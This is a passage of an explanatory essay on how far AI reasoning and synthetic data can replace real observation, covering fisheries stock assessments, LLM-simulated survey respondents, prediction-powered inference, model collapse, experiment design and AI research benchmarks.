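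The researchers also calculated which new data would help most. An accurate estimate of how heavily boats were fishing in the latest year reduced the error by about 15%, as much as an estimate of the biomass itself. Scientists can sometimes get such an estimate by measuring fish at a market, because few fish grow old and large where boats take most of them every year. A survey covering only the latest quarter of a fishery's history increased the error, because the model had no information about how many fish there had been before. A new survey may therefore take many years to improve the estimates. Here, better reasoning helps scientists choose a cheap measurement that can be useful sooner than an expensive survey.

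### Phantom recoveries

Even the full assessments are estimates. They may have more than 40 parameters and settings, including how many fish die of natural causes and how many young a depleted stock produces. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks and compared older assessments' estimates of the then-current biomass with the latest assessment's estimate for the same year.

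The older assessments were too high for 152 of the 230 stocks, and across all stocks they were too high by an average of 11.5%. The error depended strongly on the stock's condition. In Edgar and colleagues' statistical model, 14 years of hindsight halved the estimates for collapsed stocks and raised those for healthy stocks by 23%. Older assessments of overfished stocks also often showed upturns in the last two years they covered that later assessments removed, which Edgar and colleagues call phantom recoveries. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 24 of the stocks had collapsed, compared with 13 in the latest assessments.

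Part of the reason is that scientists always have the least evidence about the latest year. A generation of fish may not appear in catches until it is several years old, and scientists learn how large it was only as boats go on catching it, so they have to wait for the data. Missing data alone would explain large errors, but not why the estimates tend to be optimistic. The researchers suspect that modellers also choose values for uncertain settings to match their expectations, and that officials and industry press for optimistic results.

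Using the latest assessment to classify the stocks can exaggerate the pattern, because that assessment also contains errors. Suppose every stock is at 40% of its peak and every assessment errs at random. Stocks whose latest assessment is 30% will have older assessments averaging about 40%, which will look too optimistic. For stocks now assessed at 50%, the older assessments will look too pessimistic. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. The problem does not affect the average excess of 11.5% across all stocks.

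Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, supported the findings. Rainer Froese helped develop CMSY, and Daniel Pauly has long argued that official figures understate overfishing. GEOMAR, the German institute where Froese works, reports that they want simpler models based on ecological principles, and more caution where estimates are uncertain. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington, one of Ovando's co-authors, was less impressed, saying that many of the recommended practices "are already in place" in comments on Saving Seafood (2024), a fishing-industry news site. But Edgar and colleagues found no less bias in recent assessments than in older ones, so existing practice had not removed it.

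The study itself re-examines existing data. A manager who learns from it that assessments of depleted stocks tend to be too high can set a lower quota this year. The correction is less useful for judging any one stock, because the errors vary so much. Half of the older estimates were either more than 10% below the latest figure or more than 32% above it.

### Forecasts for forests and lakes

Ecologists have tested their models in other ecosystems by running forecasting contests. The US National Ecological Observatory Network takes the same measurements at 81 field sites. In a contest that uses its data, teams submit forecasts of quantities such as leaf greenness and water temperature before the instruments record them. The organisers compare the forecasts with simple baselines, such as assuming that nothing will change or using the average for that day in past years.

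In 2024 Kathryn Wheeler and colleagues reported the first results for spring leaf growth. Eighteen models, including the baselines, had forecast the greenness of eight deciduous forests, and those based on the historical average for the day of the year did best. In 2025 Freya Olsson and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 forecasts for seven lakes, made up to 30 days ahead. Ten of 29 models beat the baselines for water temperature, and 6 of 15 did so for dissolved oxygen. The models improved on the baselines most in lakes where conditions differed most from past years.

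Ecologists have far fewer examples to learn from than weather forecasters do. A forest has one spring a year, and most of the network's records cover only about a decade. Better models have clearly helped in some lakes, but these contests can't show how much of the remaining error a smarter forecaster could remove.

Models of where species live often fail in new places. In 2012 Seth Wenger and Julian Olden compared several kinds of model using the locations of brook trout and brown trout in the western United States. Flexible machine-learning models fitted the data extremely well, but did worse than simple linear models in regions they had not been trained on, unless the researchers limited the flexible models' complexity. For example, a flexible model might learn that a trout lives above 2,000 metres, when the fish needs cold water. That rule would fail further north, where streams are cold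 at lower altitudes.

Olivier Broennimann and colleagues showed in 2007 that spotted knapweed, a European plant that has invaded western North America, had spread there into climates it did not occupy in Europe. A model based on its European range failed to predict the full extent of the invasion. Other plants or insects may have kept knapweed out of such climates in Europe. If so, records of where it grows in Europe would not show that it could survive in them.

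### Making observation cheaper

AI can also help ecologists collect far more data, which may matter more than extracting more from old records. In 2018 Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks on 3.2 million pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The system could label 99.3% of the pictures as accurately as teams of volunteers, saving more than 17,000 hours of work. BirdNET similarly identifies thousands of species from sound recordings. Many projects would otherwise leave most of their pictures and recordings unexamined.

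Such systems give ecologists many more observations, each of which costs less, whereas substituting for data would mean reaching an answer with fewer. The cameras must still be in the right places, and a ten-year trend still takes ten years to record. Sara Beery and colleagues found in 2018 that programs for recognising animals made many more mistakes at camera sites that were not in their training data, so people still have to label some pictures from each new area.

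Cheaper observation could provide one of the unknowns in fisheries. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues used AI to find ships in satellite images from 2017 to 2021, and estimated that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Satellites can't detect fish below the surface, but they can help measure how much boats are fishing. In the example of the two stocks, that could be enough to tell which stock was being fished. If the boats and nets had not changed, effort between years 3 and 5 would have fallen by almost two thirds if the stock was large and stayed about the same if it was small. But the radar satellites Paolo's team used date only from 2014, so they can't be used to estimate how heavily boats fished in earlier decades.

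## Simulated people in place of survey and experiment participants

Researchers now ask language models to answer surveys and take part in experiments in place of people, and companies sell such answers for polling and market research. A model can produce a thousand answers in minutes, while a thousand interviews can take weeks. Social scientists can easily check simulated people by putting the same questions to real ones, whereas fisheries scientists can rarely check a simulated stock against the fish in the sea. Comparing the simulated and real answers directly tests whether synthetic data can replace real data.

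### Where the answers come from

Most researchers use a simple prompt, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). The prompt describes a person, such as a 45-year-old woman in Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican, and then gives a question and the possible answers. The researchers repeat this with many descriptions that together match the population, and average the answers. To simulate an experiment, they show some of the simulated people a message, perhaps an argument for vaccination, and take the difference between the average answers of those who saw it and those who didn't as the predicted effect.

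Everything the model has learned about the people it simulates comes from earlier human data, mostly text, including reports of past polls and experiments. Its answers are therefore a form of prior knowledge. They may be accurate on a question that pollsters have asked for decades, but on a new question the model has to extrapolate.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for using simulated people comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 of these for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). The experiments had measured 476 effects on 105,165 Americans. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate the participants. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least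 as high as human forecasters achieved. GPT-4 can't simply have memorized the results, because the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data.

The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In a commentary on it, the economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1. Researchers can halve the predictions, but they know to do so only because someone ran the real experiments.

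GPT-4 did less well at predicting the results of field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday life, and differences in how demographic groups respond, with low correlations for both. *The AI interviewer* cites a test on 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity or social norms. Those experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

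Newer models can forecast field experiments well when researchers ask for the result directly instead of simulating each participant. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested six models by giving them the plans of economics studies. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, and their results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations.

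This accuracy can be expressed as the size of a trial that would be equally accurate. After Vivalt subtracted the random error in the trials themselves, Astra's average squared error was 0.0145, in squared standard deviations. A simple trial with n people per arm has an average squared error of 2/n, so the forecasts were about as accurate as trials with 138 people per arm. Part of this accuracy takes no skill, since most effects are small and always predicting zero was as accurate as a trial with 52 people per arm. A few papers with very large errors also account for much of Astra's average error. A forecast with this average accuracy would be valuable to a researcher who can afford 100 participants per arm, but would add little to a trial with 2,000 per arm.

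### A model trained on choices

Researchers can train a model on what people did in experiments instead of relying on general text. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in *Nature*, describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama trained further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data and did well on some tasks it had not seen.

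Critics suspected that Centaur had learned statistical patterns in the experiments more than how people think. In a test covered by Live Science, they replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A. Centaur still often gave the answers that people had given to the original task. Such patterns are enough to predict the next choice in a familiar experiment but are much less useful for one that nobody has run.

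Training a model on human responses can still help it predict people's answers in new studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. This training made the model's predictions match the spread of people's answers 36% better in studies it had never seen.

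### Twins of real people

A stricter test is whether a model can answer as a particular person would. In social science, a digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about a real person (in clinical trials, the term means a prediction of how a patient would fare on a placebo). An early study built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when asked again.

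Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20. It was 0.145 when the model received only 14 demographic facts, so hundreds of further answers added little. They mainly used GPT-4.1 but also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and no version exceeded 0.23.

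The two studies measured different things. A twin can match many of a person's answers by giving the answers that most people give. On Peng and colleagues' accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect, twins scored 0.748, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation of 0.20 measures how well the twins predict which people will score higher than others on a given question, and social scientists usually need that kind of prediction.

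The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answer was typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking only five to ten people. The twins were also too well informed. They reproduced a famous result about default options in the classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

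Simulated people who share a description also tend to agree with each other more than real people do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 simulated Europeans from 28 countries, each based on a real respondent to the European Social Survey. The attributes in the descriptions, such as age, religion and politics, accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers to 15 questions about their attitudes. The same attributes accounted for 47% of the variation in the simulated answers from GPT-5-mini and 62% in those from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

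Simulated participants can turn a moderate difference between groups into a stereotype. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) found that digital twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, especially for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Yet in the survey experiments, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A model's errors about a group can therefore differ between tasks, and researchers can't correct them without asking members of the group.

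### Other countries and other prompts

Simulated participants can give realistic answers and still produce wrong estimates of a treatment's effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated an experiment that had tested 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The models predicted individuals' answers almost as accurately as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error.

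When Li and Ji added examples of answers from similar real people to the prompt, the simulated answers became more realistic, but most of the estimated effects became less accurate. Claude 3 Haiku's error for climate action rose from 8 to 44 points. Researchers who had only an ordinary survey to check against would have chosen this prompt, because they could have seen that the answers improved but not that the effect estimates got worse.

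The models made these errors partly because they linked beliefs to behaviour too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. All three models are much weaker than the best current ones. Vivalt's results suggest that the best current models make fewer such mistakes, although her trials tested different things.

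*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that the bias in language models' answers to the World Values Survey also varies by topic, so a correction that works for questions about religion may fail for questions about employment.

### Old questions and new ones

Adding more simulated people does not correct these errors. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) tested several approaches that companies use. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. If the error had been random, ten times as many people would have cut it to about 2.2 points, so almost all of it was bias.

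One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points. These researchers published their results with Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so benefits from unfavorable findings about simulated ones. But its results fit the independent studies, and Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used a test with a public answer. In 14 races, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4.

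Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasting from measuring. Forecasting an election without talking to anyone is fine, because the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. But most surveys measure opinions that nobody will measure any other way, so if simulated people replace the real ones, no later result will expose any errors.

### Correcting a model with a small survey

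Social scientists can use a biased model safely if they also question some real people. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, published in *Science*, developed a general method. Suppose researchers have descriptions of N people from a census and a survey of n people drawn at random from the same population. They use the model to predict an answer for everyone in both groups. The estimate of the average answer is

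(1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)),

where f is the model's prediction, X̃ⱼ describes a person in the census, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the description and real answer of a person in the survey. The first term is the average simulated answer. The second is the model's average error among the real people, which corrects the first.

Suppose the model predicts 64% support for a new tax among 10,000 people in the census. It predicts 61% among the 200 people in the survey, but only 52% of them actually support the tax. The model is 9 points too high for the survey group, so the researchers correct the census prediction to 64 − 9 = 55%. That is 3 points above the survey result because the survey happened to include too few of the kinds of people the model predicts will support the tax.

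Without the 200 real people, the researchers would have only the 64% figure, with an apparent margin of error of about 1 point. They would have no way to tell that 64% was probably far too high.

The correction removes the bias but has random error of its own. If the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones and have a correlation ρ of 0.8 with them, the combined estimate is as precise as a survey of 476 people. If ρ is 0.3, it is only as precise as a survey of 141, which is worse than using the 200 real answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying all the predictions by a number b, whose best value in this example is close to ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the estimate is then about 53%.

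With the best b, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)),

where σ² is the variance of people's answers. As N grows, N/(N + n) approaches 1 and the saving approaches the limit set by the 1 − ρ² rule. The table gives the number of real people who would provide the same precision as 200 real people plus the simulated ones.

| Simulated people | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 216 | 429 |
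| 10,000 | 219 | 537 |
| 1,000,000 | 220 | 555 |
| No limit | 220 | 556 |

With ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of simulated people can substitute for only 20 real ones. The simulated people must also be based on descriptions of people outside the survey, because simulating each of the 200 participants fifty times would give 10,000 answers but no information about the rest of the population.

A correlation of 0.3 is much more realistic than 0.8. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, with census data on many more people. Models trained on real survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7 to 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.33. Language models produced smaller gains.

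Better models could raise these figures only up to a point, because people's recorded characteristics leave most of the variation in their answers unexplained. In the European survey, even a perfect model given the same attributes would reach a correlation of only about 0.44 with individuals' answers. With such a model's predictions, a survey of 200 real people could be as informative as one of at most 248. Wei and Zhu cite a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's early lives to predict how they would be doing at 15. The best model explained about 23% of the variation in families' material hardship and 19% in school grades.

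The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported is consistent with this, because it was calculated across the average effects of different experiments. Individual differences mostly cancel out in those averages, so a model can predict which message works better without predicting whom it will persuade. Researchers can use such a forecast as prior knowledge about the effect, but it does not raise the correlation between individual people and their simulated versions.

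The same correction works in experiments. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when the correction makes experiments more precise, and provides software that helps researchers divide their budget between real participants and predictions.

### Models trained on their own output

Simulated answers could also make later models worse if those models are trained on them. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on real text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

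When each model is trained on the previous model's answers, rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1 person in 100 holds an unusual opinion, and each new model learns only from 100 answers that the previous model produced. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 answers don't include the opinion. If it is missing, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Larger batches only slow the loss. Digital twins already vary less than people do, so a model trained on their answers would start with some of the variety missing.

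Keeping the real data greatly reduces the problem. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares what happens when each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier training data and when it is added to that data. In a simple regression model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, successive generations contribute at most 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on times the original error, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times that error. Language models also showed no collapse in experiments that kept the real data.

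Some researchers dispute that this is a complete solution. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites arguments that accumulation only delays collapse, and that collapse can occur even when real and synthetic data are mixed. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "collapse", which some researchers use for an error that keeps growing and others for any lasting loss of quality. In the regression example, the error stops growing but can still be 64% higher than with the real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough.

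### Simulations that obey known laws

Training a model on its own output can be harmful, but AlphaFold 2 benefited from it because the predictions were about real protein sequences and DeepMind kept the measured structures in the training data. More generally, synthetic data are useful when the program that generates them contains knowledge that the researchers' data lack.

Physical laws are the best source of such knowledge. In September 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States recorded gravitational waves from two black holes that had merged. Nobody had observed such a merger before, so there were no earlier recordings to compare with the signal. But physicists had used supercomputers to solve Einstein's equations for many possible pairs of black holes and calculate the waves each pair would produce. By comparing these synthetic signals with the real one, they worked out that the black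 holes were about 36 and 29 times as heavy as the Sun.

The information in the synthetic signals came from the equations, which physicists had tested for a century on planets, starlight and pulsars. The computers worked out consequences that nobody could have calculated by hand. The equations also applied to black holes that nobody had observed, whereas a language model has no comparable laws for predicting people's answers to a new question. If the equations had been wrong for gravity as strong as a black hole's, the synthetic signals would have been wrong too, and physicists could have discovered the error only by comparing them with a real signal.

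Demographers can simulate the age structure of a country's adult population decades ahead with fair accuracy, using known death rates and assumptions about migration. They can do this because everyone who is 30 today and survives will be 40 in ten years. No equally reliable rule predicts what those people will think about a new tax.

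## Choosing experiments so that fewer are needed

When no theory or model predicts a result well enough, researchers have to make observations. But they can choose which ones to make, and they can learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as from hundreds of badly chosen ones.

### How much a result should teach

Researchers can compare experiments before running them by calculating each one's expected information gain, which is how much they expect its result to reduce their uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability they give to hypothesis i. The expected information gain is then

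EIG = H(before) − Σ P(y) H(after seeing y),

where the sum covers every possible result y.

Suppose a biologist thinks that one of four genes makes a certain enzyme, and gives the genes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits. An experiment that shows whether the first gene is the right one has an expected gain of 1 bit, and the same experiment on the fourth gene has one of 0.54 bits. But if the experiment on the fourth gene costs a third as much, it has a larger expected gain for the money. An experiment for which all four hypotheses predict the same result has no expected gain, however precise it is.

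Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 tests, but ten are enough if the chemist tests mixtures. The chemist numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and mixes one pool for each digit, containing every compound that has a 1 in that position. If only pools 1, 4 and 9 kill the bacterium, the active compound is number 1001000010, or 578. Each pool is equally likely to work or fail, so each test gives one full bit of information.

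In 1943, the economist Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples to test American army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood from several men and test them individually only if the mixture was positive. If 1 man in 100 is infected, groups of 11 need about 20 tests per 100 men. If 1 in 10 is infected, the best group size is four, and the laboratory needs about 59 tests per 100 men. If more than about 31% are infected, pooling saves no tests. Pooling saves the chemist so many tests because active compounds are so rare.

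### What breaks the saving

A single wrong result among the ten pools leads the chemist to the wrong compound. If each test is wrong one time in ten, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises this to 92% and takes 50 tests. That is still far fewer than testing every compound once, which would also produce about 100 false alarms. But pooling can add errors, because a mixture of 512 compounds may contain too little of the active one to have any effect. Real pools therefore usually have to be much smaller.

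Several causes can also confuse the results. If compounds 1 and 2 both kill the bacterium, the ten pools give the same results as if only compound 3 did. Two compounds might also work only in combination. Testing compounds singly would then find nothing, and there are 523,776 possible pairs. A clever chemist could still find the pair in 20 tests. If the chemist adds compounds to a mixture in numerical order, the mixture starts to work when the second member of the pair goes in. Repeated halving finds that point in ten tests, and ten more find the partner in the same way. But the chemist would have to suspect a pair was involved, and a third compound that blocked the effect would make the search fail.

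The true answer may also be missing from the list. If none of the compounds works, every pool fails, just as it would if compound 0 were the active one. One extra test of compound 0 would reveal the mistake. Most of science has no such simple check, because researchers can calculate expected information gain only for hypotheses they have thought of. An astronomer in 1860 could have used this calculation to choose the best places to look for Vulcan, but would not have arrived at curved spacetime that way.

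AI systems tend to leave "no effect" off their lists of hypotheses. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 language models research puzzles from recent papers and asked for hypotheses. Every model proposed "no effect" or "no difference" less often than the papers' human authors did. The researchers attribute this to scientists seldom publishing such findings, which leaves few of them in the models' training data. If a drug does nothing, an AI that lists only the ways it might work will waste experiments deciding between false hypotheses. Researchers can easily tell a model to include "no effect", but that doesn't help when the missing explanation is one nobody has thought of.

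### Fewer experiments can take longer

A search with few experiments may still be slow if the design of each experiment depends on the last result, because the waiting times add up. The table shows how long the chemist's searches would take if every test took a week and the laboratory could run any number of tests at once.

| Search | Tests | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One active compound, each tested singly | 1,023 | 1 |
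| One active compound, ten pools mixed in advance | 10 | 1 |
| One active compound, repeated halving | 10 | 10 |
| Interacting pair, every pair tested | 523,775 | 1 |
| Interacting pair, step-by-step search | 20 | 20 |

A chemist with cheap, quick tests might accept a 20-week step-by-step search to avoid running half a million tests. An ecologist who gets one result each spring would need 20 years for the same search. Step-by-step searches are also a poor fit for drug trials with slow outcomes. When results are slow, good reasoning is most useful for planning a single round of experiments that will be informative whatever the outcome.

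### A robot that chose its own experiments

Ross King's team built Adam, one of the first machines to choose and run its own experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how this robot studied yeast genes. Adam stored biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, and ran them with laboratory robotics. It then used the results to revise each hypothesis's probability.

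The team reported the savings in *Nature* in 2004. The robot grew yeast strains that each lacked one gene. A strain missing a gene needed to make an amino acid would grow only when the robot supplied the right chemical, which showed what the gene did. The robot chose each experiment by weighing the cost of the chemicals against how much the result would narrow down the hypotheses. This method cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

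The hundredfold saving is relative to choosing experiments at random, which no biologist does, so it is a poor guide to how much a laboratory would gain. The robot performed about as well as people did on the same task. It was working on a pathway that biologists already understood, so the true answer was available to it. Adam later made new discoveries about yeast genes. King considers them the first that any machine made through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

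### AI against expert researchers

More than 20 years later, an AI model beat experts at choosing experiments in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) created eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist harmful prompts. To measure judgement rather than programming skill, they had the person or model under test only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI, the same in every case, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours and last up to 120 hours in all.

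The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying their topic and could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient on that task.

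Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280 for Opus 5.5 and about $9,100 for a human. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled more steadily, every 14.6 months.

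In one part of the experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn tested directly whether thinking can replace experiments by making an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model began writing down predicted results and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the interval ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error possible given the random variation between runs. Researchers have little reason to run an experiment if they can confidently predict its result, so this ability reduces the number they need.

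The models succeeded by combining and adjusting known methods. When Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions, they found none with a truly new component. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the test may not give anyone much reason to invent. The test also supplies the problem, while choosing a good problem is a large part of science. In a separate Anthropic test of 92 pairs of research proposals, Claude Fable 5's choice matched experienced researchers' preference 60% of the time. The company estimates that a human researcher's choice would match 77% of the time.

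These gains may be smaller in a laboratory or at a field site, partly because the tasks came with a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. A biologist often has no such score and has to decide what would count as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this too could be chance. The models also handled random variation badly. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This would be a bigger problem in biology, where measurements usually vary much more.

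Researchers can also restart a computer experiment from exactly the same point and change one thing, which an ecologist can't do with last summer. And 40 hours of computing is enough for many rounds of experiments, each informed by the last. A researcher whose experiments take months gets only a few rounds, and so has fewer chances to benefit from choosing experiments well.

### More ideas than experiments

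AI now saves many scientists time, mostly on work other than experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

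These are the scientists' own estimates, and the study recruited them through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Nearly half of those who save time also spend more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI produced. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. A growing backlog could therefore consist of valuable hypotheses that have not yet been tested, or of plausible ideas that nobody would have bothered to write down before.

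Faster thinking alone can shorten a project only by the time taken up by thinking. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 40 are thinking and 60 are waiting for six ten-week rounds of experiments. Instant thinking would cut the project to 60 weeks. If better choices of experiments also halved the number of rounds, it would take 30. It would still take at least ten weeks, the length of one round, unless the researchers needed no experiments at all.

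Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examines similar scenarios using 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), it estimates that AI could eventually increase scientific output up to 16-fold, but that current models about double output in computational fields, and that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

### The scarcity inversion

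DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, asks what would limit science if machines did nearly all computer-based research work better and more cheaply than people. He describes a "scarcity inversion" in which hypotheses, software and analysis would become plentiful. The scarce inputs would be good choices of what to study, access to the physical world, validation of results, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

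He raises a serious objection to his own argument. Choosing questions and validating results both involve reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or authority that only an institution can give.

This reply is right about measurements, but it doesn't establish how many science will need. If AI produced ten times as many ideas worth testing and also cut the tests per discovery to a tenth, a laboratory would run as many tests as before and make ten times as many discoveries. Measurement becomes a tighter constraint only if the number of ideas grows by a larger factor than the number of tests per discovery falls. The survey offers some evidence that this is happening now, but AI's judgement is also improving. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National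 Laboratory and points out that its facilities would become more valuable if he is right.

AI could also increase the demand for observations. Tomašev and colleagues note that if AI becomes better at tailoring treatments to particular kinds of patients, fewer patients will be eligible for each treatment, and recruiting enough of them for trials will take longer.

DeBardeleben gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations narrow these to 40, a laboratory chooses six to make, and the instrument's schedule has room for only two. This filtering avoids thousands of measurements, as long as the simulations are right about the extreme environment. If they are wrong, all 40 candidates may share the same fault. He recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the program's underlying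 assumptions. Such experiments will often look like a poor use of time by the program's own estimates, because those estimates assign a low probability to the assumptions being wrong.

### Mathematics needs no measurements

Progress has been much faster in mathematics, where a proof settles a question without any observation and a computer can check the proof if it is in a formal language such as Lean. DeBardeleben cites a public table of the largest known networks in which every point has a limited number of connections and any two points are only a few steps apart. Between January and early October 2026, mathematicians and their AI systems replaced 192 records, in 80 of the table's 126 categories. He cautions that older records are incomplete and that the count doesn't show how much AI contributed.

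In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. It used as many as 10,000 agents to produce the proof. Mathematicians can check the argument without measuring any fluid, but it doesn't establish whether anything similar happens in real water, because the equations treat water as continuous and ignore its molecules.

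Mathematicians now have trouble keeping up with new proofs. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind calls this "proof indigestion" in the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). More reasoning can ease this problem, since AI can help check and explain proofs, but it can't shorten a biologist's wait for a cell culture to grow.

### Automating the laboratory

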